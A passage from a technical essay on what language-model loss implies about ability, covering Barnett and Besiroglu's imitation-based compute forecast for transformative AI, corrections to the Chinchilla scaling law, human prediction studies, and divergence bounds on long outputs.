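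Failing to pass for human does not show that a model lacks human ability. Barnett and Besiroglu point out that a program can play Go extremely well while being easy to tell from a human player. Knowing too much can also reveal that a witness is a chatbot. Jones and Bergen found that interrogators were especially likely to be right when they chose a witness as the human because it did not know something. A model may therefore be able to do a task long before it can pass for a person doing it. The loss at which it passes is low enough for competence but may be lower than necessary, so the computation needed to reach that loss is an upper bound on the computation the ability requires.

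A model can write a scientific paper with plausible measurements without measuring anything. Suppose a paper gives the melting point of a new compound, and the preceding text narrows it only to a range. The best possible text predictor spreads its probability over that range and has no excess loss. When it writes its own paper, it picks a number from the range. The number looks right, but nobody has measured it, and reducing the loss further can't correct it because the loss is already at its minimum.

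One reply is to use a stronger judge, since the definition of k-performance allows the judge tools and unlimited time. But as with the weather report, the loss on text alone cannot predict how soon a judge who can check the facts would succeed. A better reply is to claim only that passing would show the model can reason and write like a scientist when someone supplies the data. That would be a major ability, though only part of scientific research.

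A model that imitates everything people write will pass for a typical author, not the best one. GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test by imitating a 19-year-old who, according to its prompt, had no broad knowledge of the world. The test therefore shows, at most, that the model can match such a person in a short chat.

Barnett and Besiroglu avoid part of this problem by defining k relative to an expert at the task. An accurate model also has to adapt to its context, so if a paper opens like the work of a leading mathematician, the model should continue it at that level. But a low average loss does not guarantee that it will, so the loss has to be measured on text by people who are good at the task. For example, if experts wrote 1% of the text, an excess loss of 0.1 nats per token on their portion would add only 0.001 to the average. If the model predicted the rest perfectly, that average would correspond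 to a k of 1,758 tokens, but the ideal judge would recognise the model's imitation of an expert after about 18.

Readers often judge by features that have little to do with ability. In Jones and Bergen's study, judges made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. A reader who looks for stock phrases may accept a proof with a false step in the middle.

The natural reply is to choose judges who check the work, for example by running the program or verifying each step of the proof. Even these judges cannot identify the model by its mistakes if experts make the same ones equally often, but then the model is no worse than the experts in that respect. However, this reply weakens the forecast, because a slowdown factor of 50 makes human-level performance look much closer by assuming that the judge misses most of the evidence. That assumption is harmless if the judge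 misses only small differences in word frequency, but not if the judge also misses errors. The forecast should use the slowdown factor of a judge who overlooks only what does not affect the quality of the work, but nobody has measured it.

Even a k equal to the length of the work is too short, because k is only an average. A judge who reads exactly one document of that length and has to choose is already right about 83% of the time. The table shows how much larger k has to be before one document gives the judge little evidence, on the assumption that the evidence comes in many small pieces.

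| k, as a multiple of the document's length | Ideal judge right after one document | Largest possible gap in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 65 points |
| 10 | 62% | 23 points |
| 100 | 54% | 7 points |

The last column shows the furthest the model's success rate could fall below the expert's, if success is visible in the text. The real gap could be much smaller, because the judge may be relying on differences in style.

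A finished document may also be much shorter than the work behind it. A one-page proof can take months of failed attempts. This makes it harder to train a model that passes, but it does not weaken the inference. If the model keeps producing new one-page proofs as good as an expert's, it does not matter that it never wrote out the failed attempts. The objection is stronger when the job consists of many documents that must agree with one another, such as a research programme or a large piece of software, because k then has to cover all of them. Barnett and Besiroglu allow for this by giving a wide range of required values for k, from about 3,100 tokens at the 15th percentile to about 142,000 at the 85th, and they call any choice of k extremely speculative.

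### Predicting text and writing it

A "human-level" loss can mean either the loss a person would have when predicting other people's text or the loss at which a model's own text passes for a person's. A widely cited presentation confused the two when it gave humans a perplexity of 12 and GPT-3 one of 20.5, as if people were better at prediction. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, traced the 12 to a study in which people rated how human various sentences seemed and made no predictions. The researchers in that study fitted a curve relating these ratings to the perplexities of weak models, then extended it far beyond the data to reach the rating of human text.

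Shlegeris and colleagues used two online games to measure directly how well people predict text. In the first, 60 players worked through web pages, guessing each next token. They were right on 29% of 18,530 guesses, while GPT-3 was right 56% of the time on the same dataset. Even GPT-Neo-125M, which has only 125 million parameters, beat every player. Practice helped little. The seven players who made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, scored between 26% and 32%.

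Guessing one token does not show what probabilities a person would give the others, so the second game estimated human perplexity. Its 54 players saw a passage and two possible next tokens, the real one and one that GPT-2 small had produced. They judged how likely each was to be the real one by choosing from 11 probabilities between 1% and 99%. The researchers combined 1,640 answers to estimate how much probability people gave to the correct token. People did worse than GPT-2 small, which has 117 million parameters.

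The size of the gap is uncertain. Players did not know how the tokenizer splits words, and the gap in the guessing game shrank considerably when the researchers counted only whole-word tokens. In the second game, some players found the scoring hard to understand, and people who are bad at stating probabilities get a high perplexity even if they understand the text well. A few hours of practice is also very little compared with the years that experts spend on chess or Go. Shlegeris and colleagues accept that some people might beat small models with enough practice, but think it very unlikely that anyone could beat much larger ones.

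The result's implications for ability are more disputed. GPT-2 small predicts better than people but writes worse. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer has to find only one reasonable continuation, while a predictor has to give suitable probabilities to all of them. Prediction also benefits from knowledge that doesn't affect a text's coherence. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that a good next-token predictor may still be poor at planning, and that the models may have predicted better than people because they store more general knowledge.

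Later evidence supports the explanation from stored knowledge. In the opinion article *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, Oh and Linzen (2026) compare models with people using reading times, since people read predictable words faster. Among earlier models, those that predicted text better also matched human reading times more closely. In studies from about 2022 onwards, the relationship reversed, because the models could predict words that readers did not expect. One cause is the models' memory for facts. For example, a model can complete "Elvis Presley was born in the city of" with "Tupelo", a fact many readers do not know. Llama 3 was trained on as many as 15 trillion words, while an English-speaking child meets at most about 100 million by the age of 12. Models also have almost perfect access to earlier text, so they can predict a repeated passage nearly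 word for word, which readers cannot do.

Beating people at predicting text is a much easier standard than writing text that passes for theirs, because people don't have to predict what others will write in order to write themselves. A biographer of Elvis, for example, only has to know or look up where he was born. GPT-2 small already beat people at prediction, but the students in Ippolito and colleagues' study could still tell a larger GPT-2's prose from human writing 71% of the time, within 192 tokens.

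## Scaling laws, the lowest possible loss and forecasts of human-level AI

A model's excess loss determines how long it can pass for a human. To turn this into a forecast, Barnett and Besiroglu used a scaling law to estimate how much computation it takes to reach a given excess loss.

### The Chinchilla law

The law comes from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to about 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and fitted one formula to the final losses:

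L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The term A/N^α is the loss due to the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the loss due to limited training. Both shrink towards zero as N and D grow, leaving E, the lowest possible loss. The fitted constants were E = 1.6934, A = 406.4, α = 0.3392, B = 410.7 and β = 0.2849.

Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so its size term is 0.085 and its data term is 0.142, which add up to an excess loss of 0.227 nats per token. The 0.25 used earlier comes from the rounded constants in the paper's main text, where β is 0.28.

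### From computation to length

Training takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter per token, so the total computation for a model with N parameters trained on D tokens is C ≈ 6ND. For Chinchilla this is about 6 × 10²³ FLOP.

With a fixed budget, a larger model has to train on fewer tokens. The loss is lowest when a 1% increase in size would reduce it by as much as a 1% increase in data:

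αA/N^α = βB/D^β

This condition keeps the two parts of the excess loss in a fixed ratio as the budget grows. Combined with C = 6ND, it makes the best N grow as C^(β/(α+β)) and the best D as C^(α/(α+β)). The two exponents are 0.46 and 0.54, so size and data should grow at nearly the same rate. Substituting the best N into A/N^α gives

excess loss ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β)) = C^(−0.155)

The length k is inversely proportional to the excess loss, so k grows as C^0.155. Doubling k takes about 88 times as much computation, and making it ten times longer takes about 3 million times as much. The relationship between computation and k is linear only on a chart with logarithmic axes, although Barnett and Besiroglu describe it simply as linear.

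*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the balanced split minimises only the training loss for a given budget, and that many developers instead train a smaller model on more data because it is cheaper to run. This raises the loss only slightly. Under the corrected constants discussed next, a model a quarter of the best size, trained on four times the data, has about 12% more excess loss than the best model for the same budget. A balanced model could reach the same loss with about half the computation.

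### A correction to the constants

Barnett and Besiroglu later helped check the law their forecast depended on. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) could not get the original data, so they recovered 240 of the training runs from the positions and colours of points in a published chart. They fitted the same formula to these runs and got different constants.

| | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
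|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| B | 410.7 | 2085.43 |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |
| Chinchilla's excess loss | 0.227 | 0.157 |
| Exponent linking k to computation | 0.155 | 0.178 |
| Extra computation for twice the k | 88 times | 49 times |
| Extra computation for ten times the k | 2.9 million times | 410,000 times |

In the original fit, Hoffmann and colleagues mistakenly averaged the errors over the training runs instead of adding them up. This made the numbers so small that the fitting program stopped before finding the best constants, as one of the lead authors confirmed. The mistake also explains the paper's very narrow confidence intervals, which Besiroglu and colleagues calculate would have required about 600,000 training runs.

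The original constants imply that a model of Chinchilla's size should train on about 70 tokens per parameter, but Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla on 20, following two other methods in the same paper. The new constants also give about 20, which is a good reason to prefer them. However, losses read from colours are accurate only to about 0.01, and the new estimates of A and B have large standard errors.

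*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the original advice on balancing model size and data is robust to changes in the details of the analysis. The finding provides little evidence about E, the lowest possible loss, because E adds the same amount to every model's loss and so doesn't affect the calculation of the best N and D.

### What the floor is

Hoffmann and colleagues write that E "should correspond to the entropy of natural text". E is the loss at which their curve levels off when extended to infinite model size and data, not a direct measurement of that entropy. Both estimates of E are below the range of the colour scale on their chart of losses, which runs from 2.00 to 5.00.

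E equals the entropy of the text only if the formula keeps holding as model size and data grow without limit, and the models could eventually learn everything predictable about the text. If this kind of model has a weakness that no amount of size or data can fix, E includes the loss that weakness causes, and the entropy is lower than E. If progress slows further beyond the range of the fitted data, the loss could level off at a value other than E.

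In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Claude Shannon estimated the entropy of English by having a person guess the next letter of a text repeatedly until the guess was right. A letter guessed on the first try carries little information, and one that takes many tries carries more. From the numbers of guesses, Shannon calculated that the entropy was between about 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter when the person could see the previous 100 letters.

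Thomas Cover and Roger King replaced guessing with betting in *A Convergent Gambling Estimate of the Entropy of English* (1978), because the number of guesses does not show how confident the person was. Their alphabet had 27 symbols, the letters and the space, and a winning bet paid 27 times the stake. Someone who always bet half of their money on the correct symbol would multiply it by 13.5 each time, which corresponds to one bit per symbol. Cover and King estimated the entropy of English at about 1.3 bits per symbol.

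We can compare these figures with E by assuming that a token is about four characters long. Shannon's range then becomes 1.7 to 3.6 nats per token, with Cover and King's estimate at the top. Chinchilla's loss of about 1.9 nats is well below 3.6, so 3.6 cannot be the floor for Chinchilla's training text. One reason for the difference is that a bettor's result is that person's own cross-entropy loss, which is an upper bound on the entropy, and people are poor at predicting text. The texts also differ, since web pages contain punctuation and repeated boilerplate, and Shannon's and Cover and King's samples did not. Both estimates of E fall inside Shannon's range, but that range is nearly 2 nats wide, about ten times Chinchilla's excess loss, so we can't use the human experiments to decide which estimate is better.

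The choice of E matters more as models improve. The table shows how many tokens the ideal judge would need to reach 90% confidence for three possible measured losses.

| Measured loss | Tokens needed if E is 1.6934 | Tokens needed if E is 1.8172 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.95 | 7 | 13 |
| 1.85 | 11 | 54 |
| 1.82 | 14 | 628 |

At a loss of 1.95, the two floors give estimates within a factor of two of each other. At 1.82 the estimates differ by a factor of 45, and a loss of 1.81 would prove that the higher floor is too high. Long before a model could pass for human over the length of a scientific paper, the uncertainty about the floor would be much larger than the excess loss we want to measure.

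The formula itself may also be wrong far from the data. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a rival formula and tests both on training runs outside the range used for fitting. In one test, the Chinchilla formula fitted almost perfectly within the range, with an error of 0.77, but its error far beyond the range was 2.46. The rival formula was much more accurate within the range but hardly better far beyond it, with an error of 2.32. When both formulas were fitted to fewer runs, the error far beyond the range rose to 9.82 for the Chinchilla formula and fell to 1.57 for the rival. A close fit to existing models is therefore weak evidence that a formula will hold for much larger ones.

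### The 2023 forecast

Barnett and Besiroglu asked how much computation would be enough to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did. They assumed that a language model would qualify if it could pass for a human expert over a long enough text. Their two uncertain inputs were the slowdown factor and the required k. The 15th to 85th percentile range was 9.85 to 289 for the slowdown factor and 3,129 to 141,714 tokens for k. Both distributions are lognormal, so the medians are about 53 and 21,000 tokens.

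Here is the calculation for the two medians, using Hoffmann and colleagues' constants:

1. A human judge should need 21,000 tokens. The ideal judge needs 53 times fewer, or about 395.
2. At 90% confidence, the excess loss has to be 1.758 ÷ 395 = 0.00445 nats per token.
3. Chinchilla's excess loss is 0.227, which is 51 times larger.
4. Reducing the excess loss 51-fold takes 51^(1/0.155), or about 10¹¹, times as much computation.
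5. Chinchilla used about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, so the answer is about 6 × 10³⁴.

With the corrected constants, the answer is 3 × 10³², about 200 times lower, because Chinchilla starts closer to the lowest possible loss and the excess loss falls faster as computation increases.

The best model for 6 × 10³⁴ FLOP would have about 4 quadrillion parameters and train on about 2 quintillion tokens, roughly 100,000 times as much text as Llama 3 was trained on. The law assumes that all of this text is new to the model and of the same kind as before. Nobody could carry out such a training run, so the calculation only shows what the formula implies.

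The distribution around this figure is extremely wide. If the two inputs are independent, their 15th-to-85th percentile ranges combine into a range of about 4 × 10²⁷ to 8 × 10⁴¹ FLOP. Because the exponent is small, a 10-fold uncertainty in either input becomes a 3-million-fold uncertainty in computation. Barnett and Besiroglu criticise an earlier forecast by Ajeya Cotra, based on comparisons with biology, because its estimates spanned more than 20 orders of magnitude. The middle 90% of the distribution from their own inputs spans about 23 orders of magnitude.

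These inputs also put about 8% of the probability below 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly the size of the largest training run at the time. Since transformative AI had not arrived, some of that probability had to move. Barnett and Besiroglu modelled the arrival of transformative AI as a random event whose rate increases with the size of training runs, and used the absence of an arrival so far to update the rate. Deleting everything below 10²⁵ and scaling up the rest would have treated 0.9 × 10²⁵ as impossible and 1.1 × 10²⁵ as unaffected, although if 10²⁵ was not enough, slightly more probably wouldn't have been either. How far their update reaches above 10²⁵ depends on how steeply the rate increases, which they chose without data. The update cannot change the median much, since even deletion would raise it by only a factor of about five.

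A second calculation turned computation into dates, using projections of spending, hardware prices and algorithmic progress.

Barnett and Besiroglu call the result a soft upper bound. It is an upper bound because a model can have an expert's ability without being able to pass for one, and because developers may find methods that need less compute than imitation. It is soft because it depends on the scaling law, the slowdown factor and the required k, and errors in any of these could make the bound too low. If the lowest possible loss were 0.03 nats below the fitted value (one standard error in the corrected fit), the model in the example would have an excess loss of 0.034 instead of 0.0045 and would pass for human for about 2,700 tokens instead of 21,000.

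### Criticism at the time

In the earlier example, the rare but obvious tells that Nuño Sempere described made the formula's length wrong by only a factor of two. But correcting a factor of two in k takes 88 times as much computation, or 49 times with the corrected constants, so a small error in the length causes a large error in the estimated computation.

Another difficulty is that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the scaling law to a general mixture of text. Once a developer has used all the available scientific papers, adding other text could keep reducing the average loss without making the model better at science. Barnett acknowledged that internet text may be a poor guide to how hard scientific reasoning is to learn, and wanted scaling laws for better data.

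One objection is that nobody would build transformative AI by copying people exactly. Barnett answered that the method estimates an upper bound on the difficulty and does not describe how developers will proceed. This meets the objection but makes the estimate less useful for predicting dates. An upper bound gives a date by which transformative AI should have arrived, and this one gives little indication of how much earlier it might arrive.

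Barnett acknowledged the framework's weaknesses and thought it would most likely prove useless for forecasting. His central estimate was 10³⁰ to 10³⁵ FLOP with 2022 algorithms. He based it partly on how long Chinchilla's writing stayed coherent. He reasoned that if Chinchilla could write a coherent tweet but not a coherent short blog post, the slowdown factor should be between 10 and 50.

Barnett and Besiroglu also proposed a way to find out how loose the bound is. Researchers could apply the method to noughts and crosses, chess and Go, then compare its estimates with the computation that programs needed to master each game.

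### The forecast in 2026

In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, published the company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He also disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that set performance records, had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). This FLOP figure covers pretraining, reinforcement learning and other post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026).

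In a comment on that post, Vladimir Nesov notes that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may be exceptions that used more compute, and guesses about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Fable 5.0. Even so, the numbers are smaller than many people expected. In a 2025 statement that the programmer Simon Willison reproduces, Anthropic said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model but that future models would be much bigger.

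A budget of 10²⁶ FLOP is about 600 million times smaller than the forecast's median case, or 3 million times smaller with the corrected constants. With 2022 algorithms and a slowdown factor of 53, a model trained on that budget should pass for human for only about 900 tokens, or 1,500 with the corrected constants. Yet Pachocki, writing for OpenAI, reports "transformative capabilities" in mathematics and cybersecurity in the company's recent models. Pachocki uses "transformative" more narrowly than Barnett and Besiroglu, applying it to particular fields rather than all of society, but mathematics and cybersecurity involve the kinds of expert intellectual work that their method was supposed to cover.

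All of this is consistent with the forecast, because an upper bound is wrong only if the real requirement is higher. But the bound was little help in anticipating such abilities, since someone who treated the median as a prediction would have expected them to require many orders of magnitude more computation than they did.

Better algorithms explain part of the difference, because they let a FLOP achieve more in 2026 than it did in 2022. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, attributes much of the recent improvement to algorithms and not only to more computation. Kaplan gives the same explanation for the low figures.

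Better pretraining algorithms are unlikely to account for all of it. For a model trained on 10²⁶ FLOP to reach the forecast's median k, algorithms would have had to become about 150 times more efficient every year for four years, or 40 times a year with the corrected constants. Nesov guesses that the new methods that became available in 2026 made pretraining about 3 times more efficient.

Some algorithms help more at larger scales, which could make the required computation rise less steeply with k. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a method that makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ FLOP and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. If that trend continued, increasing k tenfold would take about 640,000 times as much computation instead of 2.9 million times as much. An improvement that was equally useful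 at every scale would reduce the computation needed for any given k but leave the multiple at 2.9 million.

The other possibility is that the models gained their abilities without getting much closer to human text. OpenAI's figures support this for 2023 to 2025. As thezvi observes, the company's pretraining loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. If the loss on the same text is nearly constant, so is k for the base model, whatever the floor is, unless the loss is already very close to the floor. Yet Epoch AI found that the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, around when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning.

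For those years, then, the method was tracking the wrong quantity. Barnett and Besiroglu asked how good an imitator pretraining would have to produce, while developers were improving what a base model of roughly fixed quality could do. This is one of the routes requiring less compute that make the bound loose, but its effect was too large to correct with a better estimate of k or the slowdown factor.

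Pretraining continued to matter. OpenAI's loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3, and the abilities that Pachocki describes appeared in models with losses below 0.8 on the company's own evaluation set. That figure cannot be converted into k, because nobody knows the entropy of the text in the set. To distinguish between the explanations, researchers would need to measure how much text expert judges need to tell a current base model's output from human writing. If the judges need only a page or two, the abilities appeared long before the output became indistinguishable from human writing, and the bound was loose. If they need tens of thousands of tokens, algorithms have improved far more than Nesov's guess suggests.

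Neither result would test the forecast's central assumption, that a model with a sufficiently low loss would have an expert's abilities. Testing it would require a base model whose loss is within a few thousandths of a nat of the lowest possible, and an estimate of that lowest loss precise enough to confirm the gap is that small.

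## What a low average loss guarantees about a long output

Even a base model within a few thousandths of a nat per token of the lowest possible loss could write badly at length, because small divergences at each token add up. By the chain rule, the KL divergence between two distributions of whole texts is the sum of the average divergences at each token. An average excess loss of ε per token therefore adds up to a divergence of nε over n tokens. Chinchilla's excess of 0.25 nats per token adds up to 250 nats over 1,000 tokens. An excess of 0.001 nats per token adds up to 1 nat over 1,000 tokens and 10 nats over 10,000.

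### From total divergence to the quality of the text

Pinsker's inequality converts this total into a limit on how far the model's texts can differ from human ones. Take any feature that a text either has or lacks, such as being a program that compiles. The share of human texts with the feature and the share of the model's texts with it can differ by at most

gap ≤ √(nε ÷ 2)

The table gives this limit in percentage points.

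| Excess loss (nats per token) | 10 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | no limit | no limit | no limit |
| 0.001 | 7 | 71 | no limit |
| 0.00001 | 0.7 | 7 | 71 |

Suppose 90% of human programs of 1,000 tokens compile. At an excess loss of 0.00001 nats per token, at least 83% of the model's programs must compile too. At 0.001, the guarantee falls to 19%. At 0.25, the formula allows a gap of more than 100 percentage points between the human and model rates, so it guarantees nothing. The inequality becomes useless once the total excess loss, nε, reaches 2 nats, which takes only 8 tokens at Chinchilla's excess loss. A sharper inequality, due to Bretagnolle and Huber, always keeps the gap below 100 points, but it already allows a gap of 99.998 points at a total of 10 nats.

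These are worst cases. If a model made errors only when choosing between synonyms, its total divergence could be very large even though its essays were as good as a person's. We can't tell from the loss whether the errors are of that kind.

Pinsker's inequality avoids one problem with the formula for k, which requires the divergence on the model's own text, KL(q ‖ p), when the loss only provides KL(p ‖ q). The gap is the same whichever distribution comes first, so a loss measured on human text limits how bad the model's own text can be. The inequality also doesn't require the evidence to come in many small pieces, but it gives a weaker limit as a result. For a document of length k, it allows a gap of 94 points, compared with 65 in the earlier calculation.

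### A model that writes noise 99% of the time

Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, describe a model with an excellent loss and terrible output. They were writing about images, but the argument works equally well for text. Take a good model and a source of pure noise, and combine them:

probability of a text = 0.01 × good model's probability + 0.99 × noise's probability

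The combined model writes each text with the good model 1% of the time and with noise the other 99%. It gives every text at least a hundredth of the probability that the good model gives it, so its loss on the whole text is at most ln 100, or 4.6 nats, higher. That is 0.005 nats per token over 1,000 tokens and 0.00005 over 100,000. By the same reasoning, Chinchilla's total of 250 nats for 1,000 tokens is consistent with a model that writes perfect text once in about 10¹⁰⁸ attempts.

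The 4.6 nats fall almost entirely on the first token. Suppose the good model's loss is typically 2 nats per token, and the noise picks uniformly from 50,000 tokens, which gives a loss of 10.8 nats per token. A typical human token is nearly 7,000 times more likely under the good model than under the noise. After one such token, the odds move from 99 to 1 in favour of the noise to about 68 to 1 in favour of the good model. From then on, the combined model makes almost the same predictions as the good model.

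This also means that a prompt fixes the problem. Given two tokens of ordinary text, the combined model will almost always continue sensibly. Theis and colleagues make the same point about filling in the missing part of an image. A low loss alone cannot rule out noise when the model has no prompt, but people usually give language models one, so the example does not show that a model with a low loss is likely to produce noise.

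Conversely, a program that stores its training texts and repeats one at random writes convincingly, but it gives any new text a probability of zero, so its loss on that text is infinite. A mixture that uses this program 99% of the time and the good model otherwise produces convincing text nearly every time, and its total loss on a text is again at most 4.6 nats higher than the good model's. Theis and colleagues conclude that a model's likelihood and the appearance of its output are largely independent. This is true of models in general, but developers train language models in similar ways, so lower loss may well go with better output among the models people actually build.

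### Choosing the best of many attempts

A model with a low total divergence can be useful to someone who can recognise good text, even when a single output is unreliable. The noisy model succeeds in only 1% of attempts, but it has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts and a 99% chance in 459.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, make this precise. They ask what share of good answers the model makes at least N times less likely than they should be. Those answers are hard to find in about N attempts. The share is at most

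total divergence ÷ (ln N − 1)

With a total divergence of 1 nat, 60,000 attempts are enough to bring the limit down to 10%. With 250 nats, bringing it down to 10% would take a number of attempts with more than 1,000 digits. If the excess loss per token stays the same, the guarantee therefore weakens extremely fast as texts get longer.

In practice, the share of answers out of reach can be much smaller than this limit. Chen and colleagues trained models on a graph reasoning task with answers of several lengths. The models' total divergence grew in proportion to the length, but the share of answers out of reach did not. During training, the divergence kept falling while this share sometimes rose, so the version with the lowest loss was not always the best one to sample from repeatedly. They suggest this happens because a few answers that the model gives almost no probability can dominate the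 average loss. Once an answer is out of reach, making it a million times less likely still raises the loss but makes no difference to someone drawing 100 samples.

This matters for post-training, because reinforcement learning can reward good answers only if the model sometimes produces them. A base model's loss is only a rough guide to how often it does so.

### Missing real text and writing nonsense

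Both examples from Theis and colleagues rely on the asymmetry of KL divergence. The loss measures KL(p ‖ q), which mainly penalizes a model for assigning low probability to real text. KL(q ‖ p) would penalize it for generating text that people don't write.

Suppose people end half of their formal letters with "Yours sincerely" and half with "Yours faithfully". One model uses each ending 40% of the time and writes gibberish the other 20%. Another uses "Yours sincerely" 99% of the time and never writes gibberish.

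| | KL(p ‖ q) | KL(q ‖ p) |
|---|---|---|
| Both endings, with some gibberish | 0.22 | infinite |
| Almost always "Yours sincerely" | 1.61 | 0.64 |

The first model has a much lower loss, but most readers would prefer the second model's letters. Training on the loss pushes a model with limited capacity towards the first model's kind of error. Theis and colleagues illustrate this by fitting a single bell curve to data with several separate clusters. The curve with the lowest KL(p ‖ q) covers all the clusters and the empty space between them, while minimizing either of two other measures of distance gives a curve that fits one cluster well and misses the rest.

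Developers partly undo this when they sample. Suppose that at each step 2% of a model's probability is on tokens that make no sense, and 1% is on rare but good ones. The nonsense adds only 0.02 nats per token to the loss, but 87% of the model's 100-token texts contain some. Cutting off the least likely 3% at every step removes all the nonsense, but it also removes the rare good tokens, which appear in 63% of human texts of that length. Those tokens now have zero probability, so the loss on human text becomes infinite even though the model's writing improves, as noted earlier.

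The harm from truncated sampling becomes visible when the text it produces is used as training data. *Richness Is Not Evenness* (2026) trained GPT-2 on its own output and repeated this for nine generations, training each model on the output of the one before. Each time, it sampled only from the most likely tokens that together had 80% of the probability. Perplexity on held-out text rose from 50 to 2,189, an increase in loss from 3.9 to 7.7 nats. The vocabulary also became more concentrated, with two words picked at random from the output matching about once in 115 tries at the start and once in 48 by the end. Each round removes more of the unlikely words, which is harmless to a reader of one page but eventually leaves the model unable to predict what people write.

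### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

A model is trained to continue human text, but when it writes, it has to continue its own text, including its mistakes. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022) found in *Why Exposure Bias Matters* that exposure bias makes errors accumulate and lowers the quality of the output, and that perplexity doesn't reflect this.

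Braverman and colleagues give a worst case in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*. A model writes exactly like a human, except that at each token it has a small chance of switching permanently to random words. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, this adds at most 0.001 nats per token to the loss. But 63% of the model's 1,000-token texts will end in random words, close to the upper limit of 71% from Pinsker's inequality. Nearly all of its 10,000-token texts will too, and about 90% of the words in them will be random. A prompt doesn't help, because the switch can happen after it. The earlier model that inserted one strange string per 1,000 tokens had the same excess loss, but it returned to normal text after each string.

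The harm from a wrong token depends on what counts as success. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) separates two cases. If the output has to match a target exactly, any wrong token makes it fail. If only the meaning has to match, an error becomes serious when the text has taken on a meaning from which the model can no longer reach the target.

### The quadratic bound

Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell analysed this problem in 2010 for imitation learning, in which a program learns to act by copying an expert's recorded choices. Language modelling is a special case where each choice is a token. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) restates Ross and Bagnell's result that if a program can lose up to one point at every step, the total number of points it loses can grow with the square of the number of steps.

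The square arises because a longer task gives the program more chances to make its first mistake and leaves more steps to be spoiled afterwards. Suppose it makes a mistake on 1 in 10,000 of the expert's steps and never recovers. In a task of 100 steps, it has a 1% chance of going wrong and spoils about 50 steps on average when it does, so the expected number of spoiled steps is 0.5. In a task of 1,000 steps, the chance is about 10% and about 500 steps are spoiled, so the expected number is 50, which is 100 times higher for a task 10 times longer. A program that recovered immediately would spoil an average of only 0.01 steps in the short task and 0.1 in the long one.

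Ross and Bagnell showed that a program can perform this badly, but their bound is based on the rate of mistakes at individual steps. Foster and colleagues instead analyze the training method, and show that training on the log loss, which language models use, can avoid the growth entirely.

The argument treats each text as a whole. Because log losses add up over a text, minimising them finds the best-fitting distribution over whole texts. The accuracy of this fit depends on the number of training texts and the variety of models under consideration, but not directly on the length of the texts. If the expert always makes the same choice in the same situation, the model's text and the expert's are identical up to the model's first deviation. The chance that the model deviates somewhere is therefore the same whether we check it against the expert's text or let it write by itself, so measuring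 errors on the expert's text no longer underestimates them.

For example, suppose training selects the best fit among a million models, using 10,000 complete texts. Suppose also that each text the model writes is scored as a whole, from 0 to 1. With 99% probability, the model's average score will be within about 0.015 of the expert's. This bound is the same for texts of 100 tokens and texts of 100,000.

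The result depends on several conditions:

1. One of the candidate models has to match the expert exactly.
2. The variety of candidates must not grow with the length of the text. Using the same parameters at every step helps to ensure this, and language models do so.
3. The score for a whole text has to have a fixed maximum. If every token can earn a point, the expected number of lost points grows in proportion to the length, though still not with its square.
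4. Training has to find the candidate with the lowest loss.

Human writers also vary their choices, which weakens the guarantee. In the example, the limit rises from 1.5 points to about 6, but it still doesn't depend on the length. If every token earns a point, however, the number of training texts needed can again grow with the square of the length.

The model that switches to random words has an excess loss of only 0.001 nats per token, but this still adds up to 10 nats on every training text of 10,000 tokens. If the candidates include a model without the fault, a handful of long texts is enough to show that it fits much better. Training is therefore guaranteed to reject the faulty model, given enough long texts and a better alternative. However, a fixed excess loss per token is not equally harmless at every length.

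*A Theory of Online Learning with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) gives related limits on the number of mistakes a learner makes. If the learner sees only the final token of each sequence, the number may grow with sequence length, but at most logarithmically. The limit doesn't depend on length when the learner sees every intermediate token.

Foster and colleagues tested their theory by training networks to copy expert networks. Performance did not get noticeably worse with longer tasks when the networks made a simulated figure walk or played an Atari game. Errors did increase with length when the networks had to close a series of brackets in the correct order. They attribute this to the expert, which had to be more complex to handle longer sequences, so the second condition failed. Ordinary writing and programming seem more like the bracket task than the walking task, because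 a longer program has more earlier definitions and commitments that later code must be consistent with.

### When no model fits exactly

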